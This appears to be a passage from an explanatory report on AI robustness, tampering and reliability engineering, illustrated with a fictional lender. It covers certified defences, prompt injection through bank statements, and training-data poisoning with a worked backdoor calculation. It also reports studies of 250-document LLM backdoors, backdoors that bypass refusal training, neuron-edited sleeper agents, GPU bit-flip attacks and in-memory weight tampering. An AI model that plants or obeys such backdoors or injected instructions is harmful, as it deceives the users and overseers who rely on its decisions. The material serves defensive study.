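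Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two positions are about 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64.

Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The attack on the 10,000-pixel image changed every pixel by 0.01, so its distance was √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1. This is outside the radius. Ruling out the attack at the same noise level would require the winning answer to get more than about 97.7% of the votes.

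When an attacker moves the input, its noisy copies move with it, but after a short move they still cover much of the same region as before, and the proof relies on this overlap. Cohen and colleagues showed that, among models that initially give the winning answer 90% of the votes, the one that loses the most has a flat boundary between the two answers, at right angles to the attacker's push. In that model, a push of 0.3 leaves the winner with about 75% of the votes, and its share falls to half only at 0.64. Any other model that starts at 90% keeps at least as large a share, so the proof holds for a network of any size or design, including one that nobody can interpret.

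Suppose one unit of income in the lender's model stands for 30,000 dollars. A radius of 0.64 then means that an applicant could misstate their income by up to about 19,000 dollars, changing nothing else, without affecting the decision. But to get this protection, the lender has to add random noise, typically about 15,000 dollars, to every honest applicant's income, which will cause some mistakes. More noise tends to increase the radius but reduce accuracy. The certificate also shows only that the decision is stable, not that it is correct.

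Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it from a sample. With 10,000 copies and an allowed failure rate of one in a thousand, even a unanimous vote shows only that p_A is at least about 0.9993, which limits the radius to about 1.6 at σ = 0.5.

### Where certified defences stand

Researchers measure progress by *certified accuracy*, the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly with a proof that no change within a given radius would alter the classification. Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1 on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. At the time, no other certified defence worked on ImageNet.

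Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) raised these figures to 74% and 64% in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. Their system uses an image-generating model to remove the noise before classification, and trains the classifier on the cases where the removal goes most wrong. They certified only 100 ImageNet images, so the margin of error is nearly ten percentage points either way. The improvement over the 2019 results is clear, but the five- or six-point lead over the best earlier method they compared might not hold on a larger sample.

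Smoothing is also slow because certifying each input takes thousands of runs of the model. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) estimates the effect of the noise with a linear approximation of the network around each input, and certifies inputs nearly ten times faster.

Another approach avoids sampling by building a network with a limit on how fast its scores can change as the input changes, so the gap between the top two scores directly gives a safe distance. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach to two billion weights. Its certificates hold with certainty, while those from smoothing hold with high probability. But on ImageNet the network classified only 41.0% of unaltered images correctly and certified 22.4% at radius 1, much less than smoothing achieves.

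A certificate can understate a model's robustness. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) found that, in tests on network intrusion detectors, smoothed models withstood attacks up to 30 percentage points more often than their certificates guaranteed. The attacks came from a substitute model and didn't adapt, so weak attacks may explain part of the gap.

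A certificate can also be wrong if engineers depart from the conditions of the proof. In *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) examined systems that discard some noisy copies before the vote, such as those on which the model has low confidence. If a system discards nine copies in ten and 90% of the rest agree, putting 0.9 into the formula gives a sizeable radius, although only 9% of all the copies survived and gave that answer. In one worked example, the formula gave a radius of 0.19, but a change to the input of just over 0.10 was enough to alter the decision. Khilji and colleagues also found decisions that changed within the stated radius in a published system. Counting the discarded copies in the total restores a valid guarantee, usually with a smaller radius.

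### Why the proof does not cover meaning

Smoothing guarantees that a decision stays the same when the input numbers change slightly, but a small change to text can greatly change its meaning. Adding "never" to "the applicant has missed a payment" reverses its meaning, so the decision should change, and guaranteeing that it stays the same would lock in an error. Someone can also rewrite a whole paragraph without changing its meaning. Language models convert words into lists of numbers, but words with opposite meanings can have similar numbers because people use them in similar sentences.

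Researchers have proved narrower guarantees for text. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies language models against synonym substitution, keeping only variations that preserve the meaning. For example, it could show that a model's decision about a letter would stay the same if "late" were changed to "overdue". It doesn't cover an added sentence that tells the model to recommend approval.

*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that certification best suits the parts of a system that process images and similar inputs, and that current guarantees largely don't cover how a system follows instructions. To defend against prompt injection, Dziemian and colleagues recommend restricting what an agent can do and preventing untrusted text from determining its next action. The lender could, for example, let one model extract figures from bank statements but not let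 it recommend approval or send email.

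## How models are tampered with during training and in memory

*Tampering* changes the AI system itself, through its training data, its weights or the machine that runs it, and the damage lasts until someone finds it. An input attack doesn't change the model, so the lender can discard a malicious bank statement and keep using the model.

The developer of the lender's language model trained it on text from the public web and saved the weights in a file. The lender downloaded the file, trained the model further on examples from a contractor and put the result on a rented server. Whenever the server starts, it copies the weights into memory, and the model runs from that copy. An attacker could tamper with the model by altering the web text, the contractor's examples, the file or the copy in memory.

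Banerjee, who writes on AI computing policy, argues that a model is in some ways harder to protect from tampering than ordinary software, because false examples in its training data leave no obvious trace in the finished weights.

### How false records create a backdoor

*Poisoning* means adding or altering training examples so that the model learns something the attacker wants. The aim is often a *backdoor*, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen *trigger*.

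Suppose a contractor wants the lender's screening model to approve anyone who names a certain employer. The two-weight formula now needs a third input, which is 1 if the applicant names that employer and 0 otherwise:

z = −3 + 4 × (debts ÷ yearly income) − 0.1 × (years in job) + w × (names the employer)

The new weight, w, starts at 0. After each past loan, the training program adjusts it:

change in w = −0.1 × (p − y) × (names the employer)

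Here p is the predicted probability of default, y is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if they repaid, and 0.1 sets how far the program moves a weight at each step. The contractor adds false records of invented borrowers who owe a full year's income, have just started work, name the employer and are listed as having repaid everything. The model at first gives such a borrower a 73% chance of default, so the first false record lowers w by about 0.07. After roughly 120 false records, w has fallen to −3.2, and the same borrower's predicted chance of default is just under the lender's 10% cutoff.

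Genuine records don't reverse the change to w. None of them mentions the employer, so the last term in the adjustment is 0 and w stays the same, whether the archive holds fifty thousand genuine loans or fifty million. The false records also shift the other numbers in the formula, but genuine records mostly reverse those changes. Applicants who don't name the employer therefore get almost the same scores as before, so a test on ordinary applications wouldn't reveal the tampering.

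Careless mistakes in 120 records would have had much less effect because they would have pushed the weights in different directions and largely canceled out, as random noise does in an image.

### 250 documents

In a large neural network, the weights that respond to a backdoor's trigger also process everything else, so one might expect training on enough clean text to remove the backdoor. Earlier studies therefore assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion *tokens* (words or parts of words), that would mean about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. On this assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text.

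Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the assumption was wrong for the models they tested. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each poisoned document began like a normal one, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in gibberish. They wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

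They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the *perplexity* of a model's output by more than 50. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict, and a perplexity of 50 means that each token is as uncertain as a draw from 50 equally likely options. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. That model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but the extra text gave it no visible protection.

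The researchers also tested a backdoor that made an existing model with 6.9 billion weights switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned data between 0.1% and 5%, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the share. Phrases that only resembled the trigger did not activate the backdoor. Putting many poisoned examples in the same *batch* (the group of examples the training program uses for one adjustment) made the attack less efficient. The team suspects that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour. That would fit the lender's example, where each false record moved w a little further.

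In a third set of experiments, the team poisoned the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The trigger made the model comply with requests it would otherwise have refused, and the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

The researchers chose gibberish, a harmless behaviour, because they could measure it without further training. A backdoor with a more complicated purpose may need more examples. The largest model tested is also small by current standards, and 250 documents may not be enough for a model a hundred times its size. More training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. The speed varied with how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned text, but they had only three mixtures to compare and drew no conclusion about why. Developers train their models a great deal more after the first stage, so some backdoors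 may not survive to release.

Even so, the result means a developer can't count on the volume of clean data to dilute an attack. An attacker who can place a few hundred pages on the web doesn't need to place more as models grow.

### Datasets and models from other people

Few organisations train a language model from scratch. Most continue training an existing one on a smaller set of examples, a stage developers call *post-training* or *fine-tuning*. Both the examples and the *checkpoint*, the saved copy of the weights they start from, often come from strangers.

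*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) studied this supply chain for coding agents, which write and run programs on a user's behalf. The Microsoft researchers found that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints could both lead to *remote code execution*, in which an outsider runs commands on the victim's computer. The victim creates the backdoor by training on a poisoned dataset, whereas a poisoned checkpoint already contains one. A backdoor is more dangerous in an agent than in a chatbot because the agent already has permission to run commands.

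Attackers have long been able to hide ordinary malicious software in a model file, so that it runs as soon as someone loads the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends malware scanners as the first defence against this, but treats poisoning as a subtler problem. A poisoned model may contain no malicious program for a scanner to find, only weights that differ slightly from what they should have been.

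The trigger can also be the project a model is working on. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from the security company AISLE, describes models that a researcher there trained to repair flaws in programs. On most projects they did only that. On code from the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, they made the correct repair and also inserted a line that prints the word "Hacked" to a log. The researcher had included other operating systems in the training data so that the models would insert the line only in Linux code. The models recognised Linux from file paths and coding style, so a reviewer would have no secret word to search for. The researcher calls making such a model very simple.

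The equivalent at the lender would be a language model that summarizes most bank statements accurately but overstates income on statements from one bank. A loan officer who compared a few summaries with the originals would probably miss the error.

An attacker who can edit the checkpoint may not need any training data. *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (Microsoft, 2026) reports that Microsoft researchers turned a capable agent into a "sleeper agent" by editing fewer than ten of its neurons (the nodes in its network). It also describes using other AI agents to find such edits.

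### One bit of one weight

The lender's server holds the weights in the memory of a *graphics processing unit* (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models. Each weight is a string of bits, which are ones and zeros. In a common 16-bit format, the first bit gives the sign, the next five give an exponent E, and the last ten give a fraction F between 0 and 1,023:

weight = ± 2^(E − 15) × (1 + F ÷ 1,024)

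For a weight of 0.5, F is 0 and the exponent E is 14 (01110 in binary). If the first of those five bits flips from 0 to 1, E becomes 30 (11110) and the weight becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768.

Flipping any of the other fifteen bits is much less dangerous. Flipping the last one changes 0.5 to about 0.5005, and flipping any of the others leaves the weight between −0.5 and 1. An accidental flip of a random bit would therefore usually do little harm. But flipping the top exponent bit multiplies almost any weight between −1 and 1 by 65,536. In the lender's formula, the weight of −0.1 on years in the job would become about −6,550. Anyone who had held a job for a year would get a default probability of almost zero, whatever they owed.

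Attackers can cause such flips without permission to write to that part of the memory. Memory chips store bits as electrical charge in cells arranged in rows. Repeatedly reading one row makes charge leak from the rows beside it until some of their bits flip. This effect is called *Rowhammer*, and researchers have known for more than a decade that it occurs in the memory that ordinary processors use.

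Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) showed in *GPUHammer* that Rowhammer also works on a GPU. They attacked the NVIDIA A6000, a popular workstation GPU that cloud companies also rent out. They produced only eight bit flips in the four sections of memory they tested, but some of these could land on the top exponent bit of a model's weight. In five image-recognition models, a single such flip cut accuracy by between 56 and 80 percentage points. The University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* describes a fall from 80% to 0.1%, which is what random guessing would score on a test with 1,000 categories.

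The attacker has to run programs on the same GPU as the victim, which can happen when cloud customers take turns on one chip. Because a model that suddenly gets nearly everything wrong is easy to notice, the attack as demonstrated is suited to disabling a system rather than quietly influencing its decisions. But earlier research showed that well-chosen bit flips can also plant backdoors.

The researchers assumed that the GPU's error correction was switched off. Some cloud customers switch it off because it takes up memory and can slow the chip. NVIDIA recommended switching it on as the main defence.

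### Error-correcting memory

*Error-correcting memory* stores extra check bits alongside the data. Researchers think these GPUs keep eight check bits for every 16 bytes, enough for eight 16-bit weights. The chip treats only some combinations of data and check bits as valid, and any two valid combinations differ in at least four bits.

If one bit flips, the block is one step from the original and at least three from any other valid combination, so the chip can safely restore the original. If two bits flip, the block may be two steps from several valid combinations, so the chip can detect the error but not correct it. If three bits flip, the block may be one step from a different valid combination, and the chip then "corrects" it to the wrong value without reporting a problem.

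This protects very well against accidents. Suppose, for illustration, that stray radiation and other accidents flip one bit in one of every million blocks each month, independently of one another. A GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory has about 3.2 billion blocks, so the chip would repair about 3,200 flips a month. Two flips in the same block would happen about once in fifty years.

The eight flips in GPUHammer posed hardly any threat to such a system either, and error correction also stopped the next three attacks of this kind on GPUs. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then produced many more flips. With error correction off, it caused between 72,000 and 377,000 per gigabyte on four NVIDIA models, up to 500 times as many as the best earlier attack. There were 387 blocks with two flips, 306 of them on the A5000, and 2 blocks with three flips, both on the A5000.

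If flips land independently, the number of double flips (two in the same block) grows with the square of the number of flips, so 500 times as many flips produce 250,000 times as many doubles. On the A5000, the team caused about 94,000 flips among roughly 17 million blocks. Random scattering would put two in the same block about 270 times, close to the 306 that the team found. The number of flips therefore seems to explain most of the result, and the attackers didn't have to aim for pairs.

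The researchers then switched error correction on. They could do this only on the A6000, because they rented the other GPUs from a cloud company that didn't offer the option. They caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, and estimate that the A5000 would have one every 20 minutes. Each error makes the GPU unusable until someone resets it, which can take up to 20 minutes in a cloud system. After nine uncorrectable errors in one section of memory, or 512 in total, the GPU reports that it may be defective and qualifies for return to the manufacturer, so an operator could easily mistake a series of attacks for a bad chip.

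Error correction also failed to stop the attackers from taking over the machine. Triple bit flips went undetected. Double flips were detected, but the GPU took about a hundredth of a second to shut down, and programs could use the corrupted data in the meantime. The attackers used these errors to give an ordinary user's program full administrator rights, which would presumably let someone do much more damage to a model than flipping one bit.

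The designers of this protection planned for accidental flips, which rarely hit the same block twice. But an attacker can keep causing flips until two or three land in the same block. As with the currency fault, the estimate of one double flip in fifty years doesn't apply to an attacker who can cause one within an hour.

These experiments tested workstation GPUs from one NVIDIA generation, with GDDR6 memory. The chips in the largest data centres, such as NVIDIA's H100, use a different type of memory, which neither Toronto study tested. The researchers told NVIDIA and the major cloud companies about GPUThor in April 2026, and NVIDIA planned to publish a security notice in August.

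### Changing the answers of a running model

A model that still sounds sensible but gives the wrong advice is a bigger problem than one that has lost nearly all its accuracy. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes an attack that produces such a model, which the hardware-security company demonstrated in partnership with NVIDIA in October 2026.

The researchers remotely altered a model's weights, which raised the probability it gave for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, the altered model told a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the demonstration, adds that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users notice nothing. In Avižienis and colleagues' terms, this is a failure without a warning, and the patient has no second answer to compare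 it with.

The attack takes place after the usual checks. According to International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), Eclypsium's report describes an "integrity gap" between the model the operator verified and the one in memory producing answers. Any component with enough control over the machine can change the model in memory without changing the verified copy.

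There are many such components. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) lists software, *firmware* (the built-in programs that run a computer's parts), memory controllers and the separate processors that administrators use to manage servers. The computer that hosts the model is the easiest target. Eclypsium warns that a subtle change could also make a coding model choose an unsafe software library or write a particular kind of insecure code.

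NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections can block this route. That reply concerns how hard it is for an attacker to gain control of a sufficiently powerful component on a well-protected machine, so it doesn't contradict Eclypsium's demonstration of what can happen afterward. Eclypsium sells hardware-protection products and so has a commercial reason to stress the danger, but two independent hardware-security experts reportedly endorsed its findings. Eclypsium also said the problem wasn't limited to NVIDIA's products.

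### How likely tampering is in practice

Researchers carried out all the attacks described so far and gave themselves the access they needed. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues do not consider it established that tampering is feasible in practice.

How much this caution matters depends on the route. Placing text on the public web is easy, and earlier researchers concluded that attackers could realistically use it to reach training data. But the attacker can't know whether a developer will collect the pages, filter them out or override their effects with later training. Poisoning a fine-tuning dataset requires access to it, perhaps through a contractor, and Souly and colleagues note that fewer studies have looked at how feasible this is. An attacker has to share a GPU to flip bits in its memory, and needs control of part of the machine to rewrite weights the way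 Eclypsium did.

In August 2026 NVIDIA fixed a flaw in NemoClaw, its software for running AI agents, that let an attacker change an agent's model without the training data or physical access to the computer. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) explains that a malicious web page could reach the local program that served the model and alter the model. Researchers showed that the change persisted. NVIDIA rated the flaw 8.1 out of 10 for severity.

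A lack of known victims is also weaker evidence here than it would be for most crimes, because a good backdoor does nothing visible until its trigger appears, and even then the result may look like one of the model's ordinary mistakes. If the lender discovered that it had approved a bad loan to an employee of the contractor's chosen company, it would probably attribute the loan to the model's usual error rate.

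### Signing and attestation

The lender can at least check that nobody has changed the model on its way from the developer. The developer computes a *hash* of the file, a short number that changes completely if even one bit of the file does, and uses a secret key to turn the hash into a *digital signature*. The lender computes the hash again and uses the matching public key to check it against the signature. An attacker who alters the file can compute a new hash, just as the eavesdropper recalculated the checksum on Alice's message, but can't sign it without the secret key.

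A valid signature shows that the file hasn't changed since the developer signed it, but the model may already have been tampered with by then. If someone had poisoned the training data a year earlier, the developer would unknowingly sign a model with a backdoor, and the lender's check would succeed every time.

*Attestation* extends the same idea to the machine. The processor and GPU record measurements of their own hardware and software, and sign the record with keys built into the chips. NVIDIA runs a service that compares these measurements with a reference for a known good system. The machine receives secrets, such as the key that decrypts the model, only if the measurements match. If an attacker had replaced the GPU's firmware beforehand, the machine would fail this test and the weights would stay encrypted.

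The comparison typically happens once, at start-up, so it doesn't slow the model down afterwards, but it also doesn't detect later changes to the weights. The table shows which changes each safeguard would normally detect.

| What the attacker changes | Signature on the file | Attestation at start-up | Error-correcting memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, before signing | No | No | No |
| The model file, after signing | Yes | Only if it measures the file | No |
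| Firmware, before start-up | No | Yes, if it measures that firmware | No |
| One bit of a weight in memory | No | No | Yes, and repairs it |
| Three bits in the same block | No | No | Not reliably |
| Weights, through software that controls the machine | No | No | No |

Error-correcting memory doesn't detect a malicious weight that software writes in the normal way, because the chip calculates new check bits to match and the value looks as valid as a legitimate one. Rechecking the weights while the model runs would help, but an attacker who controls the machine might also control the program that does the checking.

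Attestation also depends on the chips that sign the measurements. NVIDIA's service combines the GPU's report with one from the main processor, which relies on protections called TDX in Intel chips and SEV-SNP in AMD chips. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes how researchers defeated both in September 2026. They used a small device between the processor and its memory to feed the processor old encrypted data in place of new. An attacker must control the server and have a chance to install the device, which rules out most outsiders but not a dishonest employee of the company that rents the server to the lender.

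## What reliability engineering does against failures and attacks

Signatures and attestation help the lender confirm that it is running the model it chose, but a genuine model can still make bad decisions. *Reliability engineering* is the discipline of making failures rare and limiting the harm from those that still happen. Engineers developed it for machines long before anyone applied it to AI. Pan and colleagues argue that its methods are still a usable foundation if engineers reinterpret some terms. For example, a repair may mean retraining a model, and engineers may have to count an agent's tool calls instead of hours of operation.

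### What counts as a failure

In the programme that Pan and colleagues propose, the lender first writes down what the system is for and what would count as failure. A good definition of failure is that approved borrowers defaulted much more often over a year than the model predicted, because this would rarely happen if the model's estimates were accurate. A single default is a poor definition, because the lender approves anyone with an estimated risk below 10%, so some approved borrowers will default even if every estimate is exactly right.

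For an agent, the definition of reliability has to cover how it works as well as what it achieves. An agent that reaches the right decision after opening a credit file it had no permission to read has failed. If an agent notices that a payslip is missing and hands the application to a loan officer, Pan and colleagues would count that as reliable behaviour, even though the agent didn't finish the task.

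The lender then states the operational envelope. It might cover only salaried applicants in one country who use the current form, and require a named version of the language model and a fixed set of tools. Loan officers handle all other applicants.

### Listing failures in advance

Next, engineers use *failure mode and effects analysis* to list in advance the ways the system could fail. For each failure, they record the cause, the effect, how someone would notice it and what would prevent or limit it.

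Pan and colleagues distinguish four levels of failure, so that the list doesn't stop at the model:

1. A technical component fails when the model, its data or the software around it gives a wrong result, as when the screening model misjudges the factory town.
2. The operational loop fails when each output looks plausible but the agent picks the wrong tool, trusts an outdated note or keeps retrying.
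3. An agent's conduct fails when it goes beyond what it has permission to do.
4. The network or its governance fails when agents lose a crucial fact as they pass work along, or when nobody has the job of stopping the system.

One incident can involve all four. In the security tests that turned into real break-ins, the agents found an open route to the internet, continued past the intended limits and acted on strangers' systems without permission, while the people running the tests had too little oversight of the environment. Closing that route would have fixed only the first problem.

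A short analysis for the fictional lender might look like this.

| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | How the lender would notice | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimates are too low in one town | The main employer has closed | Far more defaults than expected | Missed first payments rise in one postcode | Send that postcode's applications to a loan officer |
| Online applicants look safer than they are | The model treats capital letters as a sign of low risk | The lender approves bad loans | The average estimate drops when the new form appears | Remove capitals before scoring, then retrain |
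| A foreign salary looks enormous | A programmer forgot to convert currencies | The estimated risk is close to zero | The income is far outside the usual range | Convert currencies and block implausible values |
| The language model obeys text in a bank statement | Nothing firmly separates instructions from data | The model recommends a bad loan | The recommendation doesn't fit the figures | Let the model extract figures only |
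| One employer's staff almost always get loans | Someone added false training records | A fraud ring collects the money | Approvals there exceed what debts and income would predict | Check where training records came from |
| An applicant gets the wrong decision letter | The agent mixed up two files | The applicant makes plans around a false answer | The letter doesn't match the database | Have a separate program compare them before sending |

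The column for how a failure would be noticed is often the hardest to fill in. Defaults take months to appear, so the lender needs an earlier sign, such as a missed first payment. The table also contains only failures that somebody thought of, and few people would have thought of the capital letters failure before it happened.

Pan and colleagues rank risks from agents that break rules by multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity. Like the Princeton team's safety score, this product can hide a rare disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent addresses 2% of letters wrongly, costing 50 dollars each, and that in one application out of 100,000 it leaks a credit file, costing 100,000 dollars. Both risks average one dollar per application. A day of testing would reveal the first problem, but even a test on 10,000 applications would probably miss the second.

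### How much a clean test proves

How many tests would be enough? Suppose the system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials in a row go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean run would be a surprising piece of luck. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time, so the highest value still allowed satisfies

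(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the *rule of three*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug researchers use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in their trials. If the lender's system handles 300 test applications without a failure, the lender can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%.

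To show that the failure rate is below one in 100,000, the lender needs about 300,000 trials without a failure, or six years of applications. By then the economy and the model would have changed. A single failure would raise the upper limit on the rate to about 4.7 ÷ n, where n is the number of trials, and the lender would need roughly 474,000 trials in total.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to the tests that AI companies run before releasing a model. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, can at best show that a model complies with fewer than about one in 174 such requests. That is useful evidence about common problems. If a model misbehaved on 1% of requests, 299 trials would have a 95% chance of exposing the problem. But a model that misbehaved on one request in 1,000 would still pass all 520 about 59% of the time.

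The trials also have to be independent, and test writers often produce many prompts by rewording a few templates. If a model handles one version well, it will probably handle the others well too, so each rewording adds less evidence than a fresh prompt. With m prompts per template and a correlation of ρ between their results, a standard correction is

effective number of trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

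With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1 between results from the same template, the 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent prompts. This raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

Running more trials cannot fix a test whose inputs don't resemble real use. For example, a clean result on salaried applicants puts no limit on the failure rate among self-employed ones. When Kaur compared two sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, though, so the test prompts could still be close to what real attackers write.

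Testers can learn more from each trial by choosing conditions likely to cause failures. Pan and colleagues describe *accelerated testing*, in which engineers run a system harder than usual, feed it corrupted inputs or make its tools fail. The lender could test its system on applications with missing payslips and salaries in yen without waiting for customers to submit them. This finds weaknesses quickly, but the failure rate in these tests isn't the rate customers will experience.

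A skilled search can also make a clean result more convincing. Kaur gives a made-up example of an expert campaign that would break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If it fails to break a system, the odds that the system is safe rise ninefold. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean trials to give equally strong evidence that a harm rate is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000. But the whole campaign counts as a single trial, however many prompts the expert tries. To weigh the result, readers need to know how often the same campaign succeeds against a model known to be capable of the harm. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report that rate.

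### Monitoring, and a case from driverless cars

Test results go out of date, so the lender keeps checking the system in use. It can watch the inputs for changes, such as a sudden rise in student applicants, long before it knows who will repay. A sensitive alarm catches changes early but wastes staff time on false alerts, so the right sensitivity depends on whether late or false alerts do more harm. AI agents need a check before each action takes effect. Pan and colleagues recommend sending every tool call through a separate program that the agent can't disable, while another monitor looks for actions that seem ordinary individually but, as a sequence, don't fit the assigned task.

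A count of failures is hard to interpret without knowing how much the system was used. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with driverless cars that four companies tested on Californian roads between December 2017 and November 2019. The companies reported 479 *disengagements*, occasions when a car left autonomous mode. For each company, the analysis used this formula:

expected disengagements in a month = miles driven × e^(α + β × month)

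α sets the company's starting rate, and β measures the trend. If β is negative, the cars are disengaging less often per mile. The last column of the table gives a 95% range, calculated from the uncertainties that Pan and colleagues report.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% | −9% to −5% |
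| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% | −4% to +5% |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, because its cars drove about 2.7 million miles, compared with roughly 98,000 for Zoox. Cruise and Pony AI clearly improved. Cruise's rate would fall by more than half in a year if its 7% monthly decline continued.

Waymo's monthly disengagement counts had about twice the variance expected if disengagements happened independently at a steady rate per mile, perhaps because the routes or the cars changed. After allowing for this extra variation, Pan and colleagues could not distinguish Waymo's trend from no change. They conclude that the honest response is to keep monitoring and not to report progress.

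The data are old, and they count disengagements rather than crashes. They would miss any incident in which a car did something dangerous but stayed in autonomous mode. The lender would have the same problem if it measured failures by how often loan officers overrule the model, because officers don't notice every mistake.

### Repairs and the evidence they cancel

After a failure, someone has to record it, find the cause, make a repair and check that the repair worked. The last step is easy to skip. Suppose the lender's agent sent 12 wrong letters in 10,000 applications before a repair and 5 in the next 10,000. If the repair had done nothing, chance alone would still produce a split at least that favourable about 7% of the time, so the lender should keep counting wrong letters before concluding that the repair worked.

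Some causes are ordinary engineering shortcuts, such as skipping documentation. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 60 studies and identifies 31 types of shortcut, which it links to 6 safety hazards and 12 security vulnerabilities. One type is the "undeclared consumer", a program that uses a model's output without the model's developers knowing. If the lender's developers had forgotten about the pricing program, they might repair the screening model and leave the wrong interest rates in place.

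After a repair, some of the existing evidence also no longer applies. The lender's earlier tests used the old weights, and retraining may have changed decisions that nobody meant to change. Pan and colleagues therefore recommend a written *reliability case*, which sets out the system's purpose, operational envelope, definition of failure, measurements, test results, monitoring plan and known limits. It also lists the changes that require new tests.

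For the lender, those changes would include a new application form, a move into another country and any update to the language model. If an outside developer updated that model without telling the lender, the case would describe a system that no longer exists. The lender could avoid this by insisting on a fixed version.

Systems that modify themselves make the problem harder. Pan and colleagues propose treating every change that such a system keeps as a repair, with its own version number and independent tests, and having a person confirm the important ones. A higher test score isn't enough, because the system may have learned to exploit the test.

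### Three checkers and a shared mistake

Engineers often protect against a failing part by adding spares. Suppose the lender has three models check each application and follows the majority. If each is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong when exactly two fail or all three do:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

That is 0.03%, a large improvement on 1%. Now suppose a tenth of each checker's failures come from a cause that affects all three, such as a convincing forged payslip. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. The shared cause strikes 0.1% of the time, and each checker also fails separately about 0.9% of the time:

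0.001 + 0.999 × (3 × 0.009² × 0.991 + 0.009³) ≈ 0.0012

The majority is now wrong about 0.12% of the time, four times as often as before. Adding two more checkers would reduce this only to about 0.10%, because all five would still accept the forged payslip. Without the shared cause, five checkers would reduce the error rate to 0.001%.

For language models, a tenth looks optimistic. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, though independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli used a formula much like the one for reworded prompts:

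effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

With nine models and an average correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while independent voters with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the models' "mistakes" may be defensible readings. But the panel was also worth only about two independent votes on a separate test that asked which of two answers was better.

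The same pattern appears in mathematics, where answers are less open to dispute. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. No voting system can get those problems right, because none of the models gives the right answer. The rate was about 2.5 times what would be predicted from how often pairs of models fail together, so pairwise comparisons can make a large panel look safer than it is.

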